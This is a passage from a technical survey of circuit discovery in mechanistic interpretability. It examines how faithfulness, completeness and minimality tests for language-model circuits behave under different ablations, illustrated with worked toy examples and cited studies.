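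The clearest levelling off in these studies concerns how often the search selects an edge, not how large the edge's effect is. On the copying task, adding edges that appeared in fewer than three conditions made almost no difference in the larger models. But every edge counted had already passed ACDC's cutoff, τ, in at least one condition, so a different τ would have changed which edges were counted.

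## What a high faithfulness score shows

Whichever rule sets the cutoff, researchers usually justify the resulting circuit by its faithfulness. Wang and colleagues measured faithfulness as the gap between the circuit's average logit difference and the model's. Many later studies use a ratio instead, which Mueller and colleagues write, up to notation, as

$$f(C) = \frac{m(C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

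Here $m$ is the output metric, usually the average logit difference. Its value is $m(C)$ when everything outside the circuit is ablated, $m(M)$ for the intact model, and $m(\varnothing)$ for the empty circuit, where every component is ablated. A score of 0 means the circuit recovers nothing, and a score of 1 means it matches the model's average.

The score depends on the empty circuit as well as the circuit under test. Suppose the model's average logit difference is 3 and the circuit's is 2. If the empty circuit's is 0, the circuit scores 0.67. If it is −3, as it might be when the replacement activations come from sentences with the names swapped, the circuit scores 0.83.

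### Scores above 1

A circuit scores above 1 if it favours the right answer more strongly than the model does, which can happen when it leaves out components that oppose the answer. In the earlier example with ten large supporting heads, 134 small ones and one opposing head, and with the empty circuit at 0, the scores are:

| Circuit | Logit difference | Faithfulness |
|---|---|---|
| All 145 heads | 2.902 | 1.00 |
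| All except the opposing head | 3.402 | 1.17 |
| The ten large supporting heads | 3.000 | 1.03 |
| The ten large supporting heads and the opposing head | 2.500 | 0.86 |

The ten-head circuit scores close to 1 because its omissions nearly cancel out. It lacks the small heads, which add 0.402, and the opposing head, which subtracts 0.5. Adding the opposing head, which has the largest effect of any head in the network, moves the score further from 1.

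*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) criticizes, for a similar reason, the benchmark score that averages a method's distance from perfect faithfulness. If a method correctly gives opposing components high absolute scores, its circuits include them, which lowers faithfulness and makes the method look worse. The criticism seems fair for small circuits, although the benchmark's other score has the opposite fault of rewarding methods that leave opposing components out.

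Faithfulness scores can be far above 1 in practice. *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models* (2024) reports a faithfulness of 3.48 for a circuit that handles one type of temporarily ambiguous sentence. When the researchers lowered the cutoff for including features, faithfulness moved unevenly toward 1. This suggests that the original circuit was missing features that restrain the full model.

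### Errors that cancel across prompts

Errors can also cancel across prompts. Suppose the model's logit difference is 3 on each of two prompts, and the circuit's is 7 on one and −1 on the other. The circuit's average is 3, so its faithfulness is 1, but it gives the wrong answer on the second prompt. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (2024) avoids this by measuring the distance between circuit and model on each prompt before averaging. Here the average distance is 4, which is larger than the model's logit difference.

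Averaging the ratio over prompts does not solve the problem, and it can give a considerably different score from taking the ratio of the averages. If the model's logit differences on two prompts are 4 and 1 and the circuit's are 2 and 2, the ratio of the averages is 2/2.5 = 0.8, while the average of the ratios is (0.5 + 2)/2 = 1.25.

Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, found both problems in Wang and colleagues' circuit for indirect object identification. Averaging the ratios gave substantially higher scores than Wang and colleagues' method of dividing the averages. On a few prompts, the circuit recovered tens of thousands of percent of the model's logit difference, probably because that difference was close to zero. They concluded that the circuit was faithful on average but not on many individual prompts, and they recommended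 reporting the worst case as well as the average.

### Performing the task or matching the model

A circuit can perform a task without behaving like the model. In the next invented example, the model and two circuits choose between "Anna", "Tom" and "them":

| | "Anna" | "Tom" | "them" | Logit difference | KL divergence from the model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 60% | 3% | 37% | 3.0 | 0 |
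| Circuit X | 95% | 4.75% | 0.25% | 3.0 | 1.56 |
| Circuit Y | 52% | 8% | 40% | 1.9 | 0.03 |

Both circuits output "Anna", so they perform the task equally well. Measured by logit difference, with the empty circuit scored as 0, X has a faithfulness of 1 and Y has 0.62. Measured by KL divergence, Y is much closer to the model. X would be the better circuit for explaining why the model gives "Anna" a higher logit than "Tom", but it lacks whatever raises the probability of "them" in the model.

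A circuit can also perform well without matching the model when the model makes mistakes. If the model is right on 90 prompts out of 100, a circuit that is right on all 100 outperforms it but gives the model's answer on only 90. That circuit could not explain the ten errors, which may be what a researcher most wants to understand. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* therefore recommends measuring the circuit's distance from the model when the aim is to explain the model's whole algorithm, including undesirable behaviour.

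### One circuit under many tests

Miller and colleagues found that the score of a fixed circuit depends heavily on how researchers ablate the rest of the model. They identified six choices, including the replacement value, whether to ablate whole components or single edges, and whether to distinguish positions in the prompt. No two of the seven earlier studies they compared had made the same six choices.

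Wang and colleagues had obtained their 87% by ablating whole heads, replacing them with averages, and treating each position separately. Miller and colleagues kept the circuit and changed the test:

- Ablating edges instead of heads gave substantially higher scores.
- Using activations from a single other prompt, called resampling, gave lower scores than using averages, although the difference was statistically significant only for heads.
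- Ablating the complement without distinguishing positions, so that a head in the circuit stayed intact everywhere, consistently gave lower scores.

Across these tests, the scores ranged from below 0% to above 100%. The median was well over 100% when Miller and colleagues ablated edges at specific positions, the method they thought best matched what Wang and colleagues had claimed about the circuit. Using more prompts to compute the averages also raised the scores.

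Some of this variation has a simple explanation. Another circuit they tested helps a model recall whether an athlete plays football, baseball or basketball. Replacing all the model's activations with averages leaves it guessing, so it is right about a third of the time. Replacing them with activations from a prompt about an athlete in a different sport makes it name that other sport, so it is never right. An accuracy of zero in the second test therefore reflects information that the ablation added. (The researchers who proposed this circuit wanted to locate where the model recalls the fact, rather than to find everything it uses, so a low score does not refute them.)

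The choice of replacement can also determine which circuit is correct. Miller and colleagues examined a tiny transformer that other researchers had compiled from a known program. The program calculates what proportion of the characters so far are "x". One edge carries only the position of each character. Resampling doesn't change this signal, because positions are the same in every prompt, so the edge is unnecessary by that test. It is essential when tested by setting it to zero, which destroys the signal. Conmy and colleagues had included such edges in the reference circuit but searched for it with resampling, so ACDC and two other algorithms appeared to fail. When Miller and colleagues removed these edges from the reference circuit, all three algorithms recovered it perfectly.

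Researchers have concluded that a set of prompts defines a task only in combination with a specified ablation. For indirect object identification, setting activations outside the circuit to zero tests for a circuit that includes whatever makes the model output a name at all. Replacing those activations with their averages over similar sentences tests for a circuit that chooses the right name, given that the model will output one.

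Later researchers have responded by using one fixed test or by reporting results from several. Mueller and colleagues' benchmark pairs each prompt with a fixed second prompt that supplies the replacement activations. This makes scores comparable but favours methods that search with the same replacement. On indirect object identification in GPT-2, circuits that EAP found with activations from the second prompt were on average 0.03 from perfect faithfulness, compared with 0.29 for circuits it found with average activations. *Causal Localization of Evidence Effects in Transformers* (2026) keeps a set of heads fixed and reports how the set's measured effect changes under removal and under patching in each direction, without assuming that one circuit is right for every intervention.

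### When the worse circuit scores higher

Ablating the complement also changes the inputs of the components that remain. A head in the circuit may receive a combination of signals it would never receive in the intact model, and a circuit could score well because it works on those signals. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this context distortion and test whether it can give the worse of two equally large circuits the higher faithfulness score.

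They first measured each circuit's faithfulness on 100 prompts with the KL divergence, using resampling, averages and zeros as replacements. They then used resampling alone on 100 other prompts to measure how often the circuit gave the same answer as the intact model, including when the model was wrong. On the Greater-Than task, they instead counted any valid year as correct. They called a pair of circuits misranked if the one with the lower agreement had the higher faithfulness.

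The first experiment edited existing circuits instead of using a search algorithm. It used published circuits for four tasks in pretrained models, and known circuits for ten tasks in small models that other researchers had built as a benchmark. Each edit replaced some of a circuit's components, from a single component up to 75% of the circuit, with the same number from outside it. Resampling misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of the pairs of edited circuits on the pretrained models' tasks and 0.7% to 16.3% on the benchmark's.

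Other replacements could do much worse. On Greater-Than, using zeros misranked 53.4% of pairs, and in those pairs the circuit with the higher faithfulness score was worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points. But averages did worse than zeros when the researchers compared the published circuit for indirect object identification with its edited versions, misranking 33.9% of pairs compared with 3.9% for zeros.

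In the second experiment, they ran four search algorithms 30 times per task and compared circuits that the same algorithm had found. Edge-SP is a method that learns a mask over the edges. These are the results for the four tasks in pretrained models, with the average loss of agreement in misranked pairs, in percentage points, in brackets:

| Algorithm | Resampling | Averages | Zeros |
|---|---|---|---|
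| EAP | 15.9% (1.82) | 23.1% (2.59) | 44.1% (4.07) |
| EAP-IG | 24.4% (1.10) | 46.2% (1.54) | 37.6% (1.44) |
| ACDC | 20.6% (0.87) | 25.2% (1.26) | 39.9% (1.40) |
| Edge-SP | 13.2% (1.96) | 18.8% (4.25) | 42.9% (11.75) |

For EAP-IG's circuits, choosing by faithfulness with averages was not much better than chance. Changing the metric did not help either. With resampling, faithfulness misranked 18.0% of all these pairs when measured by KL divergence, 16.4% by logit difference and 17.6% by probability difference.

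To test whether context distortion was responsible, Geng and colleagues selected 100 misranked pairs of circuits and restored the intact model's signals on some of the connections outside both circuits. They tried up to 50 selections of connections for each pair. In 96 pairs, at least one selection corrected the ranking, both on the prompts used for the search and on new ones. Some of these corrections are unsurprising, since restoring 80% of the eligible groups of connections undoes most of the ablation. But in 60 pairs, restoring only about 5% of the groups corrected the ranking, which is better evidence that particular replaced signals caused the error.

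The size of the losses matters as much as the number of misrankings. With resampling, the average losses in the table are between about one and two points. On most of these tasks, each circuit's agreement is measured on 300 answers (100 prompts with three replacements each), so a loss of one point is three answers. Some of these small differences might reverse on another 100 prompts. The algorithms often found circuits of similar quality, which are easier to misrank. In the first experiment, on the pretrained models' tasks, only 333 of the 2,879 pairs that resampling misranked had a loss of at least five points, compared with 10,607 of the 16,234 pairs misranked with zeros.

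The 11.75-point loss is too large to dismiss in this way, but it comes from scoring circuits with zeros and then judging them with resampling. By Miller and colleagues' reasoning, the two replacements test circuits on different tasks, so the disagreement does not by itself show that the scores from zeros were wrong. It does show that circuits selected with zeros can lose a lot of agreement under resampling. Even with resampling throughout, the KL divergence and the share of matching answers can disagree without any distortion, because a slight change in two nearly equal probabilities can change the answer. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a circuit can match the model's answers without containing the mechanism that produces them, so the failures they have shown are in ranking circuits by behaviour, not by mechanism.

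### Faithfulness and pruning

Another way to test a circuit is to use it for a practical task, such as pruning. In *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, which introduces CircuitKIT, Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026) used importance scores to prune a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. They permanently set the lowest-scoring 30% of heads and MLPs to zero and measured how much accuracy the model kept on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. They compared ten ways of scoring importance, including circuit-finding methods, standard compression methods and random choice.

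Methods whose selections were more faithful under patching tended to give worse pruned models, with a rank correlation of −0.78. Pruning by EAP-IG's scores kept 57.1% of the original accuracy, barely more than the 51.9% kept by choosing components at random. IBCircuit, a method that learns a mask, kept 98.6%.

This test measures whether a model can work without the components that a method ranks lowest. Pruning removes everything they contribute, including what patching would preserve, such as the grammar and the form of the answer. A circuit could contain the components that make the model answer "yes" rather than "no" and still need the rest of the network to answer at all. The negative correlation is therefore a reason not to use patching faithfulness to choose what to prune, but it is little evidence of whether a circuit explains the intact model. It also comes from one model, one task,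 one level of pruning and one random seed, and Seth and colleagues call it "one cell rather than a population estimate".

A related experiment suggests that faithfulness is more useful when the test resembles the intervention. Seth and colleagues stored most of a model's weights at lower precision and used importance scores to choose which components to protect. Across nine scoring methods, the model's remaining accuracy correlated significantly with faithfulness under ablation with zeros (0.73) but not with faithfulness under patching (0.23). They suggest that the damage from low precision is more like zeroing a component than patching it.

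They also found that patching a circuit's complement and setting it to zero can lead to opposite conclusions about the circuit. In a small Qwen model, they looked for a circuit that makes the model refuse harmful requests. The circuit recovered 85% of the refusal behaviour when they patched its complement, but scored −2.61 when they set the complement to zero. The negative score means that the circuit favoured complying when isolated. Some researchers clip faithfulness to the range from 0 to 1, which would have changed this score to 0 and made this preference for complying look like an absence of refusal.

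### What 90% faithfulness can claim

Faithfulness is still useful despite these failures. If a researcher claims that certain components are enough to choose the right name while the others carry activations from a different sentence, a score near zero under those conditions refutes the claim. Circuits with good independent support also tend to score well. In Geng and colleagues' study, the ten known circuits from the benchmark matched their models' answers at least 97% of the time, and the published circuit for indirect object identification did so 99% of the time. Swapping 5% of that circuit's edges for others lowered its average agreement to 94.7%, and swapping 20% lowered it to 66.2%. Faithfulness is therefore a reasonable check for large omissions but unreliable for choosing between circuits of similar quality.

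A high score supports a narrower conclusion than a low one. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) points out that faithfulness shows how much performance a circuit can support, not how much the intact model depends on it. *MechRL* (2026), which trains a search algorithm with faithfulness as part of its reward, warns that a high score may be an artefact of that reward, so it also tests whether a random circuit of the same size does as well. That comparison is useful but easy to pass. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits beat each of 100 random sets of edges, although many of their edges were interchangeable with others.

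Researchers often use faithfulness alone to choose a circuit's size. *Who Wins the Conflict?* (2026), a study of models that receive both audio and text, uses the smallest circuit with a faithfulness above 0.8, which contains 20% of the components in one model and 10% in another. A researcher who chooses 0.9 instead can claim to have found the smallest circuit tested that recovers 90% of the average metric. This claim is specific to the ranking of components, the prompts, and the method of replacing components outside the circuit.

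The score does not show that the missing 10% is unimportant. The circuit might fall slightly short on every prompt, or match the model on nine prompts out of ten and fail completely on the tenth. The score also does not show that the network has a boundary at the cutoff. In the original example with 144 heads, a 90% cutoff falls among the identical small heads, so nothing distinguishes those inside the circuit from those outside it.

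## Testing for missing and superfluous components

A faithful circuit can leave out components that the model uses or include components that make no difference. Wang and colleagues define completeness over every subset of the circuit, and a large circuit has too many subsets to check. A circuit of 100 edges has about 10³⁰ subsets, which would take about 40 trillion years to test at a billion per second.

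Yu, Niu and colleagues (2024) say in *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* that a random sample of subsets gives an unreliable answer, and Chen and colleagues share the concern. Both groups instead use a single test, in which they remove the whole circuit and check whether the rest of the network can still do the task. If it can, the circuit has left out components that are enough for the task.

### Removing the circuit

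*Sparse Feature Circuits* (2024) helped to make this test common. It used learned features as components and looked for circuits for four versions of subject-verb agreement. Fewer than 100 components accounted for most of the model's performance, although the researchers measured faithfulness only from layer 2 onwards, so the result says little about the earliest layers. To measure completeness, one puts the complement into the usual faithfulness formula:

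$$\frac{m(M \setminus C) - m(\varnothing)}{m(M) - m(\varnothing)}$$

If the average logit difference is 3 for the model, 0 for the empty circuit and 0.6 for the complement, the completeness score is 0.2. *RelP* (2025) notes that an ideal circuit scores 1 for faithfulness and 0 for completeness. Confusingly, a lower completeness score therefore means a more complete circuit.

*Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) still uses this protocol, applying it to CoLA, a collection of sentences labelled as grammatically acceptable or not. The study can also remove a single edge by setting its coefficient to zero in a linear approximation of the model. This tests the approximation, so it cannot reveal a backup that exists only in the model itself.

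Yu and colleagues measured accuracy instead of logit differences. Their method, DiscoGP, learns masks, but its training includes an extra penalty that pushes the complement towards giving every candidate answer the same probability. They removed edges by setting their signals to zero. These are their results on GPT-2 small for ACDC and the version of DiscoGP that selects only edges:

| Task | Method | Edges kept | Circuit's accuracy | Complement's accuracy |
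|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical agreement | ACDC | 3.02% | 85.2% | 54.6% |
| Grammatical agreement | DiscoGP | 2.87% | 95.5% | 21.0% |
| Indirect object identification | ACDC | 2.45% | 51.6% | 50.6% |
| Indirect object identification | DiscoGP | 2.97% | 100% | 57.5% |
| Factual questions | ACDC | 2.55% | 0.1% | 5.0% |
| Factual questions | DiscoGP | 3.15% | 96.6% | 0.34% |

Random guessing between the two names would score 50% on indirect object identification. ACDC's circuit can't choose the right name, so it must lack something the task needs. Its complement can't either, so testing the complement alone makes ACDC's circuit look more complete than DiscoGP's.

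The 21.0% for grammatical agreement is odd in a different way. If the model only has to choose between two forms, such as "themselves" and "herself", guessing would again score 50%. Reversing the complement's choices would then make it right 79% of the time, so it still has information about the right answer. Lower accuracy therefore does not always mean that the circuit is more complete.

ACDC is at a disadvantage in this comparison because it searches by patching, while Yu and colleagues tested its circuits by replacing signals with zeros. They argue that zeros are the stricter test. On indirect object identification, the signals on an edge had an average cosine similarity of 0.996 between the original and corrupted prompts, so they argue that a patched edge may still carry a lot of information about the task. The high similarity doesn't seem to be enough evidence for this, because the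 two prompts share nearly all their words. That would make the signals similar even if the small remaining difference contained all the information about which name to choose.

*MechRL* reports more recent results for seven behaviours in GPT-2 small that its search algorithm was not trained on. The circuits contained between 480 and 1,175 of the network's roughly 32,000 edges. With the circuits removed, the rest of the network had a faithfulness between −0.05 and 0.04, about the same as with every edge cut.

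### What a failing complement can miss

For six of the seven behaviours, earlier researchers had named the components responsible, so the study could also check for omissions directly. Four circuits contained all the named components. The circuit for verb agreement lacked one of 12, and the circuit for completing acronyms lacked one of eight. Yet both of their complements scored 0.00, as they would have if nothing were missing. (The earlier lists could themselves include a component that does not belong.)

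Wang and colleagues' imaginary model with two identical chains shows how this can happen. Suppose the chains are A1→A2→A3 and B1→B2→B3, and either can do the task alone:

| Proposed circuit | Does it work alone? | Does its complement fail? | Components missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| A1, A2, A3 | Yes | No | B1, B2, B3 |
| A2, B2 | No | Yes | A1, A3, B1, B3 |
| A1, A2, A3, B2 | Yes | Yes | B1, B3 |
| All six | Yes | Yes | None |

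The circuit with A1, A2, A3 and B2 passes both tests, although it omits most of the second chain. A complement fails whenever removing the circuit's components interrupts every route to the answer, which requires only one component from each route. To expose the omission, a researcher would have to remove a component such as A1 from both the circuit and the model. The model would then switch to the second chain, but the circuit would have only B2 from that chain.

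The type of ablation can also exaggerate the damage. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* found that, for both indirect object identification and Greater-Than, patching only the circuit with activations from a corrupted prompt sometimes did more damage than patching the whole model. This did not happen when the researchers set the activations to zero instead. Patching only the circuit may do more damage because the model then has to combine signals from two sentences instead of processing a single coherent one. The researchers concluded that the damage from removing a circuit is not enough to judge its quality.

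### Four kinds of minimality

A test for superfluous components has to specify what counts as superfluous. *Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* starts from any pass-or-fail standard of faithfulness, such as a KL divergence below a fixed limit, and defines four kinds of minimal circuit. Each definition is stricter than the one before:

- Quasi-minimal: the circuit is faithful, and removing at least one of its components would make it unfaithful.
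- Locally minimal: removing any single component would make it unfaithful.
- Subset-minimal: removing any set of components, of whatever size, would make it unfaithful.
- Cardinally minimal: no faithful circuit in the network has fewer components.

The study illustrates the definitions with a toy network. It has two binary inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, and six nodes. The output is 1 if an odd number of nodes are 1, and 0 otherwise. Node $v_1$ copies $x_2$, nodes $v_2$ and $v_3$ both copy $x_1$, and nodes $v_4$ and $v_5$ are both 1 when the inputs differ. Node $v_6$ is always 0. Since $v_2$ cancels $v_3$ and $v_4$ cancels $v_5$, the output always equals $x_2$.

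Now take the circuit that consists of $v_1$, $v_2$ and $v_3$:

| $x_1$ | $x_2$ | Output of $v_1, v_2, v_3$ | Output without $v_2$ | Output without $v_2$ and $v_3$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

Removing $v_2$ or $v_3$ alone makes the output wrong whenever $x_1$ is 1, and removing $v_1$ alone makes the output always 0. But removing $v_2$ and $v_3$ together doesn't change the output, because they only cancel each other. The circuit is therefore locally minimal but not subset-minimal.

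The network is small enough to check all 64 sets of nodes by hand. Sixteen of them always output $x_2$:

| Definition | Circuits that meet it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Faithful | 16 | All six nodes |
| Quasi-minimal | 16 | All six nodes |
| Locally minimal | 8 | $v_1, v_2, v_3, v_4, v_5$ |
| Subset-minimal | 5 | $v_2, v_4$ |
| Cardinally minimal | 1 | $v_1$ |

In this network, quasi-minimality rules out nothing, and a locally minimal circuit can have five times as many nodes as the smallest one.

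None of the four definitions allows a circuit to include backups. In the network with two chains, removing any single component leaves one chain intact, so the full set of six is not even quasi-minimal, although it is the network's only complete circuit. Wang and colleagues' version of minimality avoids this conflict with completeness by letting the tester remove other heads first. Anyone who searches for a minimal circuit in the stricter senses is looking for one way to produce the behaviour and will discard the alternatives.

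### Proving that a circuit is minimal

To show that a circuit is subset-minimal, a researcher would ordinarily have to test every subset of its components. But if faithfulness is monotonic, meaning that adding components to a faithful circuit never makes it unfaithful, the researcher can find a subset-minimal circuit by testing each component only once. They start with the whole network, remove one component at a time, and put it back if the circuit becomes unfaithful without it.

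This single pass is enough because the circuit only shrinks during the search. Under monotonicity, if removing a component failed early on, it would also fail later, when fewer components remain. Removing that component together with others would fail for the same reason. The toy network is not monotonic, since $v_1$ is faithful alone but $v_1$ and $v_2$ together are not. Circuits in language models can violate monotonicity in the same way if they contain heads that oppose the answer.

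*Formal Mechanistic Interpretability* proposes a stricter standard of faithfulness that is monotonic under certain conditions. It has two parts:

- Input robustness: the circuit's output stays within a chosen distance of the model's for every input in a continuous region, such as all slight alterations of an image.
- Patching robustness: the output also stays within that distance whichever activations the complement takes, among those that a region of inputs can produce.

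The region of inputs for patching must include the region used for input robustness. It must also be possible to combine activations from different inputs and get a state that some input in the region could produce. This second condition seems demanding because all the components respond to the same input and their activations are rarely independent.

Testing a sample of points cannot establish either kind of robustness, because a region contains infinitely many. The researchers instead joined the network to a copy of the circuit and gave the pair to a verifier, a program that tries to prove limits on how far the two outputs can differ. They tested small vision networks that recognise handwritten digits (MNIST), everyday objects (CIFAR-10) and traffic signs (GTSRB), and one that processes images for an aircraft taxiing task (TaxiNet). The components were neurons for the digits and convolutional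 filters for the rest. For input robustness, they compared circuits found by testing sample inputs with circuits that the verifier had approved:

| Dataset | Components, sampled | Robust, sampled | Components, verified | Robust, verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 16.5 | 46.5% | 19.2 | 100% |
| MNIST | 12.6 | 19.2% | 15.8 | 100% |
| GTSRB | 28.9 | 27.6% | 29.6 | 100% |
| TaxiNet | 5.8 | 9.5% | 6.8 | 100% |

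Adding between one and three components, on average, made the circuits robust. Verification took between three and 50 minutes per circuit, while sampling took less than half a second. Results for patching were similar, and only 33% to 63% of the circuits found using zeros or averages were robust. The guarantees apply only to small regions around the chosen images, and the researchers acknowledge that verifiers cannot yet handle state-of-the-art models.

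To find the smallest circuit, the researchers also look for blocking sets, which are sets of components whose removal makes every circuit unfaithful. In the network with two chains, A1 and B1 form a blocking set, and so does any other pair with one component from each chain. A faithful circuit must contain at least one member of every blocking set. If faithfulness is monotonic, the smallest set that does so is also the smallest faithful circuit. Here it has three components, because including a member of each of the nine pairs requires the whole A chain or the whole B chain.

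Listing every blocking set is impractical in larger networks, so the researchers listed only those with up to three components. Even an incomplete list gives a lower limit on the size of any faithful circuit. In some runs, the circuit found by the simple one-pass search was exactly that size, which proves that no smaller faithful circuit exists.

### Which circuits a computer can find efficiently

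Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) proved in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability* that, for many kinds of circuit, an algorithm that avoids these long searches is unlikely to exist. They studied multi-layer perceptrons with single neurons as the components, and mostly asked which neurons can reproduce the model's output when the rest are absent. They call such a set a sufficient circuit. The question has a local version, for given inputs, and a global version, for every possible input.

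In the table, "efficient" means the running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the network's size. "Hard" means no known algorithm is efficient in every case, and most computer scientists doubt that one exists. "Minimal circuit" here means a subset-minimal one.

| Task | Given inputs | All possible inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Find a sufficient circuit with at most *k* neurons | Hard | Hard, and probably harder than for given inputs |
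| Find a minimal sufficient circuit with at most *k* neurons | Hard | Hard |
| Find a minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Unknown | Unknown |
| Find a quasi-minimal sufficient circuit of any size | Efficient | Unknown |
| Find at most *k* neurons whose removal changes the output | Hard | Hard |

Adolfi and colleagues show that, unless standard assumptions in computer science are wrong, no efficient algorithm can guarantee even a circuit within a fixed number of neurons of the smallest. The problem remains hard even for shallow networks. For the complement test, shown in the last row of the table, checking whether removing a particular circuit stops the behaviour takes little compute, but finding a small circuit that passes the check is hard.

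A quasi-minimal circuit is much easier to find. A binary search puts the components in any order and removes the first half. If the rest still works, the search removes half of what remains, and if it doesn't, the search restores half of what it just removed. Repeating this step finds a point where the circuit works but removing the next component breaks it. For the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small, this takes about 15 tests. Trying to remove each edge once takes 32,491 tests, and repeating the passes until no single edge can be removed, which ensures local minimality, could take up to about a billion.

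Adolfi and colleagues suggest that this explains the mixed record of ACDC, which also removes one edge at a time. ACDC is efficient, so it is unlikely to solve the hard problems in general, but it is well suited to finding quasi-minimal circuits. Such a circuit can do the task and contains at least one necessary component, but many of its other components may be superfluous.

These worst-case results do not show that finding a small circuit is hard in any particular trained network, whose structure might make the search easier. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but think the evidence so far is against it. Some questions also become manageable when the set of components is small. For example, one can test whether a behaviour survives every possible removal from a set of 20 components by trying all of the roughly one million subsets.

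### Statistical tests of published circuits

Instead of searching for the worst subset, *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* treats the three criteria as statistical hypotheses. Each null hypothesis describes a good circuit, so a circuit passes unless the data provide enough evidence against it:

- Equivalence: the circuit outperforms the full model on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
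- Independence: the complement's score on a prompt is statistically unrelated to the full model's score on it.
- Minimality: removing any edge of the circuit changes the score more than removing an irrelevant edge would, at least 90% of the time.

For the minimality test, the researchers needed to know how much effect removing an irrelevant edge has. They added a random path to the circuit, assumed it was useless, and measured the effect of removing one of the path's edges. They repeated this at least 1,000 times to get a range of effects to compare with those of removing the circuit's own edges.

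They tested six circuits, two of them in small transformers compiled from known programs. The induction circuit continues a repeated sequence, for example by completing "Durs" as "Dursley" after an earlier "Dursley". These were the verdicts:

| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reversing a sequence (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| Proportion of x's (compiled) | Pass | Pass | Pass |
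| Induction | Fail | Pass | Pass |
| Python documentation | Fail | Fail | Pass |
| Indirect object identification | Fail | Fail | Fail |
| Greater-Than | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The failures on minimality mean that the circuits include edges they don't need. When the researchers removed the least important edges first, they could discard about half of the Greater-Than circuit and about 20% of the circuit for indirect object identification without making either less faithful.

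Equivalence is harder to interpret because it counts how often the circuit scores higher than the model and ignores the margin. A circuit whose logit difference was 0.01 below the model's on every prompt would fail, while one whose logit difference was 4 above the model's on half the prompts and 4 below on the rest would pass. Independence is also very demanding, since a complement that cannot choose the right answer could still fail, for instance because both it and the model score slightly higher on prompts with common names.

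A pass can also be misleading. The documentation circuit passed the minimality test, even though the researchers could remove a few of its edges without affecting faithfulness. The random edges used for comparison had almost no effect in that small model, so even a tiny effect was enough to pass. The researchers also did not study how often the equivalence and independence tests miss a real departure from the ideal. With too few prompts, a poor circuit could pass because the data were inconclusive.

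### Comparing circuits with random ones

The same study includes two easier tests, which compare a circuit with 100 random ones. The sufficiency test checks whether the circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of them. The partial necessity test checks whether removing the circuit does more damage than removing a random one in at least 90% of cases. The researchers built the random circuits from paths between the input and the output so that the circuits would be connected.

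The circuits for indirect object identification and Greater-Than were more faithful than random circuits with 90% of the model's edges. Beating such large random circuits is easier than it sounds, because they will usually lack some edges that matter. If each edge has an independent 90% chance of selection, a random circuit includes all of a given set of ten edges about 35% of the time, but all of a set of 100 only about three times in 100,000. The induction and documentation circuits outperformed random circuits with 30% of the edges.

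In the test for partial necessity, removing any of the four discovered circuits did more damage than removing the same number of random edges from its complement. But when the random edges could come from anywhere in the model, the documentation circuit failed the test.

In its random-circuit check, *MechRL* tested random sets of edges the same size as the circuit, and they had a faithfulness of 0.00 on all seven new behaviours. This is unsurprising, because a random set containing 2% of the network's edges would have about an eight in a million chance of including all three edges of a particular route.

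This check and the complement test do little to detect superfluous edges. The circuit for choosing a gendered pronoun passed both with 628 edges and a faithfulness of 0.997. ACDC found a 67-edge circuit for the same behaviour with a faithfulness of 0.94, so more than 500 extra edges raised faithfulness by less than 0.06. The study compared the methods on ten behaviours, and on nine of them ACDC found the smallest circuit with a faithfulness of at least 0.9.

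### When several circuits are minimal

A circuit can be proved minimal without being the only minimal one. The toy network has five subset-minimal circuits. One is $v_1$ alone, and the others each combine $v_2$ or $v_3$ with $v_4$ or $v_5$. They suggest different explanations of the same behaviour. The circuit $v_1$ copies $x_2$, while the circuit with $v_2$ and $v_4$ computes $x_2$ from the value of $x_1$ and whether the two inputs differ.

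Completeness tests do not help to choose between the 16 faithful circuits. Removing any one of these circuits leaves a complement that outputs 0 for every input, so all 16 pass the complement test. They also pass Wang and colleagues' stricter test for every possible subset, because that test removes only members of the circuit, and in this network removing them has the same effect on the circuit as on the whole model. The stricter test can detect an omitted component that responds to the removal, such as a backup, but not a group of omitted components that always cancel each other out. Eight circuits, with one, two, three or five nodes, remain if every node must also make a difference.

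Choosing the smallest circuit gives a single answer in the toy network but not in the network with two chains, because both chains have three components. Even when there is a single answer, it is not necessarily a better description of what the network does. The toy network computes all six nodes on every input, and $v_1$ has priority over the others only because it gives the shortest explanation.

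Language models also seem to allow several circuits for the same task. For indirect object identification, Yu and colleagues found a circuit with more heads in the early layers and fewer in the middle and late layers than ACDC's, and it included every MLP. Some of the difference may arise because they used zeros instead of patching. But circuits can differ widely in size even under the same test. On Greater-Than, the three methods in the *MechRL* comparison found circuits of 84, 100 and 464 edges, with faithfulness between 0.93 and 0.98.

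Researchers often find a circuit first and then work out what its components do, so choosing one of several equally good circuits can determine which algorithm they report. It is more accurate to call the result "a minimal circuit" and to state the definition of minimality, the standard of faithfulness and the type of ablation.

A researcher can make a stronger claim about a component that belongs to every faithful circuit. When faithfulness is monotonic, these components are easy to identify: they are exactly those whose removal from the full model makes it unfaithful. The network with two chains has no such component, but an MLP that supplied both chains would be one. Without monotonicity, this test can pick out a component that some faithful circuit lacks. Removing $v_1$ from the toy network makes the output 0 for every input, yet $v_2$ and $v_4$ can produce the right answer without it.

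## Whether a better explanation has more components or fewer

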